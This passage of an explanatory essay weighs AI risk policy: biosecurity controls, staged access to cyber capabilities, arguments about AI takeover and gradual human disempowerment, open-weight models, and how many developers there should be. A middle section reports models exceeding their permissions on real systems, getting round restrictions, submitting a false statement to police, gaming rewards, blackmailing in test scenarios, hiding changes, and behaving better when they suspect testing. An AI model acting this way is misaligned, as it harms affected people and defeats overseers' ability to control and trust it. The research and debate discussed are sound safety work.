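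Controlling materials is a good policy whatever one thinks about AI. Bostrom proposes a similar approach, in which a small number of closely monitored companies would make DNA to order and nobody could buy a machine to make it at home. Such controls don't restrict most uses of AI. But they work only while the dangerous step requires something scarce, and governments would have to put them in place before many people had the knowledge. They would also have to cover every supplier, since an attacker needs only one that doesn't check.

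Zuckerberg argues for humility about the size of the risk. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, but this has rarely become a significant problem, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. That record is some evidence of low risk, but 30 years without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly chance was below about 10%. The record also comes from a period when few people had the necessary skill. Bostrom notes that both Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda sought biological weapons, so lack of interest can't be the whole explanation. AI could weaken any protection that came from lack of skill, but it might make less difference if the obstacles were mostly practical.

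### Waiting for harmful examples

Zuckerberg adds that the strategy should change "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". This is a sensible rule for most technologies because it avoids giving up large benefits over dangers that may never appear, and because real accidents are often more informative than predictions.

How well the rule works depends on whether the harm comes from many small events or one large one. Suppose two technologies would each do 100 units of harm if nobody changed anything, one through 100 equal accidents and the other through a single disaster. If people adopt an effective remedy after the first event, they prevent 99 units of harm in the first case and none in the second.

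The rule also requires that a change of strategy can still take effect, but a change would come too late for open-weight models that people had already downloaded. Nor does a quick response always undo the damage. In Majumdar and Chavan's numerical experiments, faster repair shortened the time an attacker kept control but didn't make a successful attack less likely. Faster repair is useful when damage builds up slowly, but it would be little help if the attacker could release a pathogen on the first day.

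Zuckerberg could reply that small incidents would probably come first. This is plausible, because a person who tries to make a biological weapon is more likely to fail or hurt a few people than to start a pandemic. But the first serious attempt could succeed, and an infection can spread for weeks before anyone recognises it as an attack.

A more cautious version of the rule would respond to warning signs such as foiled plots, suspicious orders for materials, or tests showing that a model gives novices substantial help. This would cause false alarms, and Anthropic's experience with ambiguous biology tests suggests there could be many. But a false alarm is a less serious mistake than publishing a dangerous model, which a company can't take back. Restricting a harmless model for six months delays some useful research, but the company can then release it.

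### Giving defenders a head start

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that it is more useful to look for ways to give defenders the advantage than to ask which side has it. One way is staged access, in which a company gives a new capability to defenders first, and to everyone else once defenders have had time to use it. Zuckerberg accepts a limited form of this, saying the American government might have "some period of advantage" with new systems.

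The largest example from 2026 is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic wrote that the limit on progress was now verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws rather than finding them.

Its public record of findings in open-source software shows how tight that limit is. The May figure for repairs comes from Openwall (2026), which quoted the record, and the other figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwhelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

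| | Findings | Marked as repaired |
|---|---|---|
| May | 23,019 | 97 |
| September | 26,153 | 202 |
| November | 37,966 | 217 |

The table makes the project look worse than it was, although VulnCheck calls the result a "staggering failure". The record misses many repairs, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. As of May, Anthropic had told maintainers about only 1,596 of its findings, and maintainers can't repair flaws they don't know about. Some findings were also wrong. The curl maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports, judged six to be minor and had yet to assess the other nine.

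Outsiders find Project Glasswing hard to judge. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models and criticises Anthropic for refusing to release details. Attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced, a smaller share than for flaws in general. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws were not very dangerous, but it could also be because defenders got to them first.

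The most worrying figure may be the number of duplicates, which are flaws that someone else had also found. Anthropic's record listed two in September and more than 1,600 in November. Late record-keeping may explain part of the jump, since Anthropic updates the list in batches. But other people are clearly finding the same flaws, and some of them could be attackers.

A head start is therefore useful only if it lasts long enough for repairs. If Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, as they have on average, an American company can't expect to limit a capability to chosen defenders for much longer than that. Seven months was plenty of time to find tens of thousands of possible flaws, but far too little for volunteers to check them all. Companies could get more flaws fixed in that time by paying maintainers, sending repairs along with reports, and starting with the most widely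 used software. In October, Anthropic launched an opt-in scanning service for open-source projects, but VulnCheck complains that it leaves maintainers to check the results.

Staged access also leaves out many defenders. Fifty partners can include the makers of the most important software, but not every hospital or town council that uses it. These organisations benefit only when they install the makers' repairs, and attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw in systems that don't yet have it.

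In biology, a head start of a few months would rarely be enough to develop and distribute a new vaccine, even if defenders knew which disease to prepare for. It would be more useful for improving defences that work against many diseases, such as the cleaner indoor air that Buterin recommends. But landlords, schools and hospitals would still need years to install air-cleaning equipment.

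## How control can pass from people to AI systems

Better defences help people against attackers who use AI, but they help less if people lose control of the AI systems themselves. Racing and wide distribution both rely on the builders or owners of powerful systems to decide what those systems do, and that control could be lost in two ways. A very capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended and resist every attempt to correct it. Or people might hand one decision after another to systems that follow instructions, until companies and governments no longer depend on people.

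### Goals that nobody chose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, make the best-known case for an abrupt loss of control in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers don't write a modern AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system scores well in training, and it keeps whatever goals led to high scores.
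2. Those goals can differ from the ones the engineers had in mind, and the difference may show only when the system has new options.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference, so a capable system has a reason to gather resources and to stop people from changing it or switching it off.
4. A system far better than people at planning, persuasion and technology would win a conflict with them.
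5. People would not get a second attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the second step with evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar helped their ancestors survive, but people later invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. The third step doesn't require the system to hate people. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and would prove fewer if someone switched it off.

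If this is right, nobody can win the race. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that good intentions don't help a builder who lacks the necessary science, because an AI doesn't simply pick up the preferences of whoever is closest to it. The operators of the Chernobyl reactor had a well-understood machine and a safety manual, which they neglected, but AI engineers have no comparable manual. Adler's review of the book explains the fifth step through the book's comparison with space missions. Engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars until their craft enters its atmosphere. Similarly, nobody can test how a superintelligence behaves when it is able to take over without building one that is able to do so.

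The argument makes a good case that a builder's intentions aren't enough, but a less convincing one that disaster is nearly certain. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that a rational system would attempt a takeover only if it had a realistic chance of success. Suppose a system gets everything it wants if a takeover succeeds, nothing if it fails, and 60% of what it wants by cooperating. It gains from trying only if its chance of success is above 60%. People could make themselves safer by lowering that chance or by improving what the system gets from cooperation. Salib and Goldstein hope to do roughly the second by giving AI systems legal rights. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a superintelligence's chance of success would be close to 100%. That may be true of a system far above human level, but not necessarily of the systems that come before it.

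Another sceptical essay, *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to question whether such a system would use its power against people. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks the debate about rogue AI distracts from a more basic danger, the power that superintelligence would give anyone. He worries that people who find a rogue AI implausible will wrongly dismiss the whole risk, and that much alignment research speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If Nielsen is right, it still matters a great deal who controls a superintelligence, but control by a well-meaning builder alone would not make the world safe.

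### Too slow to be in charge

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute doubts that even perfect alignment would keep people in control. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

He asks readers to imagine a chief executive whose company runs 50 times faster than she does. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours of work, or ten 40-hour weeks. If she takes an hour to consider a proposal, her staff wait more than a working week for the answer. Even loyal staff will find ways to avoid waiting. They will interpret her old instructions broadly, send her summaries, and save only the largest decisions for her. By then, they will have made most of the choices that matter, and those choices will have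 shaped her options. In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025), who works at Anthropic, calls the comparison "quite persuasive".

Aguirre thinks a superintelligence would absorb power instead of granting it. A hammer makes its user more powerful because it does nothing until the user swings it. But a system that decides better and faster than its user is most useful when the user stays out of the way. Competition between companies and countries adds to the pressure to let it act on its own. Aguirre concludes that the first builder would not keep control for long, if at all, and that being first would mainly determine who introduced an uncontrollable power into the world.

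People already control some processes that are too fast for them to react to by setting rules in advance, as when an electrician installs a fuse to cut off a dangerous current. This works because engineers know exactly which condition is dangerous. People who couldn't follow a superintelligence's plans would struggle to specify in advance which ones to block. Aguirre accepts that controlled superintelligence might be technically possible if developers used mathematical proofs of safety and increased capability very gradually, but he thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current practice.

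### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system sought power. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence institutions without trying, because institutions can't function without people.

| | What it needs from people now | How that protects them |
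|---|---|---|
| The economy | Workers, whose pay is about 60% of American GDP, and consumers, whose spending is about 70% of it | Companies have to pay people and make things they want |
| The state | Taxes, officials, soldiers and widespread obedience to the law | Governments have reasons to educate people and not to anger them too much |
| Culture | People to invent ideas, believe them and pass them on | Ideas that ruin the communities that hold them tend to die out |

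Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate the protection in the last column because they have never lived without it. The nearest examples of life without it are in states that live on oil revenue. These states depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them. South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, needed educated workers, which Kulveit and colleagues see as one reason both became democracies. If AI did most of the work, many more governments might be in the same position as the oil states.

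Kulveit and colleagues say that using one institution to correct another can move the problem instead of solving it. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and gave every citizen an income, people would depend on the state for their income, but the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Similarly, they say that asking governments to protect culture from AI would give governments more influence over what citizens think.

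In a 2023 paper, "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, explained why this process might continue even if most people disliked it. Selection occurs whenever traits vary, are passed on, and affect success. AI systems differ from one another, developers copy the successful ones, and companies that use them well grow. Suppose that companies run by AI have 10% of a market and grow by 15% a year, while companies run by people grow by 5%. The AI-run companies will have half the market after about 24 years and 90% after about 48, even if no company changes its policy. If the AI-run companies grew by 50% a year instead, they would reach those shares in about six and 12 years.

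Hendrycks fears that competition will also favour systems that deceive people or protect themselves, if such systems get better results. Customers could avoid this by selecting for obedience, as breeders did with dogs. But customers can only reject the disloyalty they notice, and much of it would be hard to see.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, applied similar reasoning to whole industries in 2021. In his "production web", automated companies trade with one another so efficiently that people can no longer stop them, and they eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't. Critch's main point is that the result doesn't depend on any particular company, because if one refuses to automate, another takes its place. Making each system obey its owner would not be enough to prevent this, since the owners would still be competing. Grey and Segerie include the production web among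 their scenarios in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and they emphasise that such risks don't require any single AI system to behave badly.

### A company that replaces its managers

An invented furniture company shows how this could happen. The company gives each of its 200 managers an AI system that recommends prices, orders and work schedules. Each manager receives 20 recommendations a day and spends ten minutes on each. The advice is good and sales rise, so the company asks for more of it. Once each manager receives 500 recommendations a day, checking one day's recommendations properly would take 83 hours, so the managers start to approve most of them unread.

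Then a competitor stops requiring human approval. Its system changes prices every few minutes and buys the best timber before the first company's managers arrive at work. The first company's board would prefer to keep people in charge, but it is losing customers, so it lets its own system act alone and keeps 20 managers for unusual cases. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI, writes that such companies might have an advantage because AIs can decide faster than people and are easier to manage, since they don't need the same kinds of motivation and pay.

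The other 180 managers leave, and students stop preparing for jobs like theirs. Kulveit and colleagues expect students to start turning away from such jobs even before AI can do the work, since few people will spend years learning a skill they think a machine will soon have. After five years, nobody at the company could run it without the system. The board can still switch the system off, but if it did, the shops would be empty within a week.

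By now the company's suppliers and banks have automated too, and they prefer customers who reply in seconds. The company sells fewer sofas because people have lost their wages, but it sells more shelving for data centres. Its directors judge the AI system by reports that the system writes, and they see no reason to object while profits are excellent.

The government gets most of its revenue from companies like this one. When residents protest that a new data centre has doubled their electricity bills, the company's AI system writes a persuasive, legal submission in the company's favour. Ministers must anger either the residents, who pay little tax, or the companies that fund the budget. They also have less to fear from protests than earlier governments did, because machines now do most of the work of the police and the army.

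Nobody has disobeyed an order in this example, and the shareholders may be richer than ever. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people live well but decide less and less. It becomes absolute if AI-run companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy is growing quickly.

The example makes each step look easier than it might be. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The objection is fair, because millions of dismissed managers would still have votes for some years. They might vote to stop the process, or cause enough disorder to halt data centre construction. But they would have to act while governments still needed them, and in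 the early years most of them would be getting cheaper goods and better services.

The gradual route also doesn't require superintelligence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose some control to systems far below that level, and that this has long been possible.

### How current models misbehave

Most evidence from current models concerns the abrupt route. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), for example, examines self-preservation, strategic deception and autonomous replication, all of which would help a system that sought power. The most detailed recent figures are about Anthropic's Claude models, partly because Anthropic publishes so much about them. The focus on Claude doesn't show that it behaves worse than other models; OpenAI's agents, for instance, carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

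In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). This rate isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking.

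In four other cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during another organisation's tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake made this untrue. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for similar behaviour. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as severe. This is good evidence that such incidents were rare, though an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four, and a reviewer built on Claude may overlook some of the same problems as the models it is checking.

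Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described milder behaviour. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. One form went to a local police department investigating a homicide. In it, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

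The hacking incidents do not look like attempts to seize power. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to weak security and to motivated reasoning and recklessness in the models. The models may have explained away signs that the internet was real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. An earlier Anthropic assessment found no dangerous, coherent goals in Claude Mythos Preview, but it did find that the model was sometimes willing to misbehave to complete its work.

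Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, has long warned of an AI takeover. One route to a takeover could start in training, which rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they may learn to game the grading.

In an experiment, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could get a high score by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The model didn't misbehave to the same degree before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. So cheating on ordinary tasks can lead to much worse behaviour elsewhere, which is a small example of Yudkowsky and Soares's second step. Developers can reduce the problem by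 repairing the environments, but there are many to repair. Anthropic found faults in more than 10% of its own environments when it reviewed them in the spring.

The experiment doesn't show how likely a takeover is, but some researchers have given estimates. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and says there is not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence. It also cites a large survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5–10% chance of extinction or a similarly bad result.

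### Better results and less reliable tests

Newer models have done much better on several tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of an Anthropic report, reports that Opus 4.5 failed one test 25% of the time and Mythos Preview only 0.8%. It also reports that in a set of coding tests, Opus 4.6's rate of destructive behaviour was 40–48% and Mythos Preview's was 18–25%. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that some older Claude models blackmailed people in fictional scenarios, and that Anthropic says it has completely removed this behaviour from newer ones.

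These large improvements are evidence against the idea that misbehaviour must grow with capability, but they don't show that developers have removed its causes. Anthropic's alignment researchers have since described agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was acting for them.

Test scores are also less reliable if a model recognises the test. Upstox reports that Opus 4.6 generally became more compliant when it suspected it was being evaluated. As an invented example, if a model misbehaves in 3% of cases when it suspects a test and 30% when it doesn't, and it suspects 90% of tests, its measured rate will be about 6%, although its rate in real use could be close to 30%. Anthropic described the effect in Opus 4.6 as moderate and said it also had other evidence, from tools that examine a model's internal workings and from the model's behaviour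 in trial use.

Records of real use avoid some of this problem. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that, in Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview, the model got around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses and was clearly dishonest in fewer than one in 500,000. But these counts include only what the monitor could recognise. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

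Overall, Anthropic judges the risk to be low. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all situations would probably have come to light, and that safeguards would probably contain much of what remained. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic is assessing its own products, but it has not rated the risk lower each time. In October 2025, its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, the company raised its rating from very low to low because the summer's incidents had made it less certain, as its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains. It gave Opus 5.5 the same rating in September.

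That rating is only weak evidence about superintelligence, because it depends partly on what present models can't do. METR (2026), for instance, thought Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research. The *Risk Report* warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The falling rates of misbehaviour have the same limitation. The experiment with cheating is more relevant, because it is about how training shapes a system's goals, and developers may train much stronger systems in a similar way. The evidence that models suspect they are being tested is also more relevant, because a more capable system will probably be better at recognising tests.

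None of these figures measures the gradual route, because a perfectly obedient model would pass every test and could still replace the furniture company's managers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

### Normal technology, law and ownership

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt both routes. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt it and rules slow its use where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish intelligence from power, and expect people to keep power by limiting what AI systems may do, auditing them and building in ways to stop them. More and more human work might then consist of supervising AI.

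AI has now solved one of the most important open problems in mathematics, but a proof needs no factory, customer or permit. Most power does depend on such things, and *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses a simulation to argue that compulsory approvals slow very intelligent systems disproportionately. For example, suppose a person has to work for 100 days on a project and wait 10 days for permission. An AI that works 50 times as fast needs only two days for the work but still has to wait 10, so it finishes the project only about nine times as fast. If the wait grows to 30 days, the person takes 18% longer, while the AI takes nearly three times as long and is only about four times as fast as the person.

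Requiring human approval is a serious answer to Aguirre's example of a chief executive who has no way to make the company wait. It works only if the people giving approval understand what they are approving and the system can't get around them. The incidents of 2026 show that present systems sometimes get around restrictions. Approvals also hold companies back most where AI is most useful, so competitors will want to abolish them, as the furniture company's rival did.

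The other common reply is that people will still own everything. In a discussion on the newsletter Understanding AI, one reader argues that responsibility will always end with a human unless AI agents get property rights, which seems politically unlikely. Owners can stop using a system, directors are liable for what their company does, and courts can seize the company's assets. This is a strong objection to any scenario in which machines simply take possession of the economy. Ownership and liability also give somebody a personal reason to watch each system.

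Another reader replies that an owner who can't understand what an AI is doing must either trust it blindly or give up its benefits. The furniture company's shareholders would face that choice. They could legally dismiss the system at any time, but they would lose most of their money if they did, and they couldn't judge whether to do it without another AI's help. Ownership also wouldn't protect people who live on wages and own no shares, who would depend on the state. The law that protects property could itself change if governments came to need companies more than voters.

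## What collective control requires, and what many AI entities do to it

Even if every owner could dismiss an AI system at will, people as a group might have no say in what AI did to their society. A million owners can each make a sensible choice and together produce something none of them wanted, as drivers do in a traffic jam. For collective control, people need four abilities:

1. To know what AI systems are doing.
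2. To reach a decision that most people accept, including many who wanted a different one.
3. To make it binding on everyone whose conduct matters.
4. To reverse it later if it was a mistake.

Governments did most of this with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production and restrict trade with countries that stayed out. They have tightened the rules several times since. Scientists later noticed that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again and traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which emissions fell. But nobody could remove the chemicals already in the air, some of which last about a century.

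Few companies made those chemicals, which made collective control easier. AI may have far more makers and users. The effect on collective control depends on what people mean by "many AI entities", which can mean many tools with many owners, many agents acting for users, or many AI systems with goals or legal standing of their own.

### Many tools with many owners

A tool does what its owner asks and then stops. Cheap AI tools help people find out what powerful organisations are doing. A resident who receives a 900-page planning application for a data centre can ask a model to find the pages on water use. But officials can't know how a million people are using tools on their own computers.

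Tools also let more people take part in public decisions, but they make participation easier to fake. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had sent more than seven million of them. Language models can now also make every fake comment sound different.

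Governments are used to the problem of making rules binding on the owners of tools. They license drivers and inspect restaurants, and this works well enough when officials can find the owner and each offence does limited harm. Legislators can relax or tighten such rules later, but they may not be able to get the tool back.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A released model is a file. One with a trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. People can run it without connecting to its maker's servers, so the maker can't switch it off, repair it or see how people use it. Removing the official download leaves every existing copy in place. A government could ban possession, but to enforce the ban it would have to search private computers, and other governments would have to do the same.

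In 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access. About a week after Meta announced the model, someone posted it publicly. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them.

Anyone who has a model's parameters can also change the model. If its maker trained it to refuse requests about weapons, they can train it a little more until it stops refusing, which takes far less computing power than the original training. A company that runs a model on its own machines can ban a user, add a filter overnight or withdraw the model.

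Permanence also has benefits. A government can't easily take a downloaded model away from dissidents, and the model's maker can't quietly change its answers or double the price. If the model can do only limited harm, this protects collective control, because people keep a tool that someone powerful might want to withdraw. The case against open release therefore depends on what a particular model can do. A company could first run a new model as a service, invite outsiders to remove its safeguards, and publish the parameters only if the altered model still couldn't help anyone do something catastrophic.

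### Many agents acting for users

An agent keeps working after its user has stopped paying attention, so a large number of agents can do things no user asked for. Suppose ten million households tell their agents to buy electricity as cheaply as possible, and all the agents wait for the low price at 2 a.m. Demand jumps and the grid fails. Each household can check its own agent's records and see that the agent followed instructions. To understand the failure, somebody has to see what the agents did together.

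AI agents might make agreement easier. The agents of 500 neighbours could work out what each neighbour would accept about a new road and propose a compromise within minutes, whereas only the few people with a free evening can speak at a public meeting. But the neighbours may not feel bound by a deal if they didn't follow how it was reached. A property company could also distort the process by paying for far more and better agents than the neighbours could afford.

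How well governments can enforce rules on agents depends on where the agents run. If five companies host nearly all of them, a government can apply a rule to a billion agents by giving orders to five companies. This is the main practical advantage of hosted agents over downloaded ones, but it would also make those companies very powerful. Agents may also be good at finding legal ways around a rule. If legislators need a year to close a loophole and agents can find another in a day, the rule will rarely work.

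In theory, a government could repeal its permission for agents at any time, but users who had come to depend on them would each want everyone else to give them up first. People can therefore lose control gradually even if no agent disobeys.

### Many AI systems with goals or rights of their own

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights, such as the right to own property. These rights would make some rules easier to enforce, because a court can fine a system that has money.

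The other three abilities would weaken. A system with its own goals may have reasons to hide what it is doing, and one with a right to privacy could refuse an inspection. Public decisions would be harder to make because software is easy to copy. If every AI system had a vote, 10,001 copies of one system in a data centre could outvote a town of 10,000 people. Legislators could give all the copies a single vote, but they would then have to decide when two copies had changed enough to count as separate individuals. Salib and Goldstein's list of rights doesn't include voting, but AI systems could also gain political influence through wealth.

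The hardest part of collective control would be reversing a decision once AI systems have legal rights. Switching off such a system might require a trial, which switching off a tool does not. If a society gave rights to a billion systems and later regretted it, the systems could argue, sue and stop working when it tried to take those rights away.

These arguments don't show that AI systems should never have rights. If AI systems have experiences that matter morally, it would be unjust for people to deny them any say. But the arguments are a strong reason to investigate whether AI systems have such experiences before creating them in enormous numbers.

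### What the number of developers does to the risk

A billion people can use agents that all come from one company, so the number of AI entities and the number of developers are separate choices. The number of developers matters most for the chance that somebody, somewhere, releases a system nobody can control. If each of n developers has a yearly chance p of doing so, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is

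1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, which is an invented figure, the results are:

| Number of developers | Chance of at least one release in a year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 86.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |

Fewer than a hundred companies can afford to train frontier models today. But openly releasing these models increases the number of actors that collective control must cover, because many people who could never train such a model could alter one and release it.

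The assumption that developers' risks are independent is doubtful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every developer's training method has the same flaw. If the flaw exists, each developer has a 10% chance per year of losing control, and otherwise there is no danger. Each developer's yearly risk is still 1%, but the chance that at least one loses control in the first year is 4.1% with five developers and about 10% with a hundred. The more likely developers are to share a flaw, the less danger each additional developer adds.

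The table also assumes that a single bad release causes a disaster whatever the other developers do. If well-behaved systems could contain a bad one, the figures would be too high. Having more developers also adds chances to discover a reliable way to control advanced AI. If each of five developers had a 20% chance, there would be a 67% chance that at least one succeeded. This would help only if the successful company shared its method and the others waited for it, and companies in a close race have reasons not to share or wait.

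Having fewer developers increases a different danger. A sole developer of advanced AI might become a ruler whom nobody could restrain, or might work for one. If the two disasters are equally bad, going from five developers to one is worthwhile only if it raises the yearly chance of such a seizure of power by less than 3.9 percentage points. Nobody knows either risk that precisely, so people can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about how many developers there should be.

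### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the most careful comparison, considers what would happen if Western countries merged all their AGI development.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. It would also end some useful rivalry, since competing companies have reasons to expose faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

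Pooling all the chips could help or hurt America in the race with China. It might lengthen America's lead and give it time to pause. But China might respond with a merger of its own, or try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A large state project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. Politicians who had justified it as the way to beat China would find it hard to stop at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead.

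It is also uncertain whether one project would be more secure than several. A single project has fewer places to break into and could rely on the government's best protection. If a thief had a 50% chance of success against any one company, three companies would give the thief an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Even if splitting the effort cut the chance against each company to one in three, the chance of at least one success would be 70%. However, spies would try much harder, and probably earlier, to steal from a project that held everything.

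It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. With no competitor, it would have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world might get much weaker ones. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice a secret loyalty in its systems. The project would also be closer to the government, partly because the president would deal with one company instead of several. Its founders could write in checks and balances, but a government can abandon such policies more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

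Forethought concludes that the overall effect is very unclear, but guesses that one project would be worse because it would concentrate power. That guess depends on its researchers' judgments that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10% and that governments could probably regulate the race between Western companies. Two years later, American law still mostly requires disclosure, so the second judgment looks optimistic. Someone who thinks that loss of control is likely and that regulation will keep failing has good reason to prefer one project.

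They are surely right, though, that good and bad versions of the same arrangement differ more than the arrangements differ from each other. A single project under real supervision would be safer than five reckless companies, but a single project that answered only to a president would be less safe than five supervised companies.

### Designs in between

Forethought suggests several compromises. A central project could be limited to basic training and safety tests, and would have to let private companies adapt and sell models almost as good as its best. Or several companies could keep developing AI, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. A further rule could require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. That would keep leads short, but thieves could then try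 to steal the weights from each buyer as well.

The simplest arrangement to imagine is five licensed developers that sell access to nearly everyone. Inspectors could know a good deal about five companies, as METR's staff may already know about Anthropic, but they could hardly work inside a hundred. An elected legislature could set the licence conditions, and voters could replace the legislature. Enforcement would be fairly easy inside one country, because the largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. The companies would host their models, so the government could order them to withdraw one. If supervision cut each developer's yearly risk from 1% to 0.2%, the five together would carry about the same risk as one unsupervised developer.

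However, supervisors may grow too close to the companies, and licensing would become less effective as training became cheaper. If the cost of reaching a given capability halved every year, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $31 million in five years, and many more companies could build it. Licensing would then have provided a five-year delay, which would be valuable only if people used it to improve defences and methods of control.

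The objection that requiring approval for every large training run is a form of centralisation is partly right, because a single body would decide for everyone. But a body that can only refuse runs has no AI of its own that it could use to seize power. It could still favour its friends, so companies and citizens would need to be able to challenge its decisions in court.

The other compromise is shared public control, in which several governments own the most powerful systems together. Members that distrusted one another would inspect the project thoroughly. If every member had a veto, any one of them could stop the project, and other decisions would be slow. If a majority could decide, an outvoted member might leave and build its own system. The agreement would also bind only those who joined. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority run all dangerous nuclear work.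 The Americans would give up their bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first, and the plan failed.

Reversal depends on more than a charter. Forethought asks what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. The best safeguard is probably to spread the project's computers across several member countries and let each country cut off the electricity to its share, so that the managers would need the members' continued consent. That protection would last only as long as the AI systems couldn't persuade, bribe or attack the people who control the electricity.

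Licensed developers seem better while the risk from each new model is small, because no single organisation controls everything. If the risk per model became large, even five careful developers would take too many chances, and shared public control would look better despite its problems.

### People who want AI minds for their own sake

Zuckerberg wants many AI systems because he thinks they will keep people safe and free. Other people would welcome many AI minds even without those benefits.

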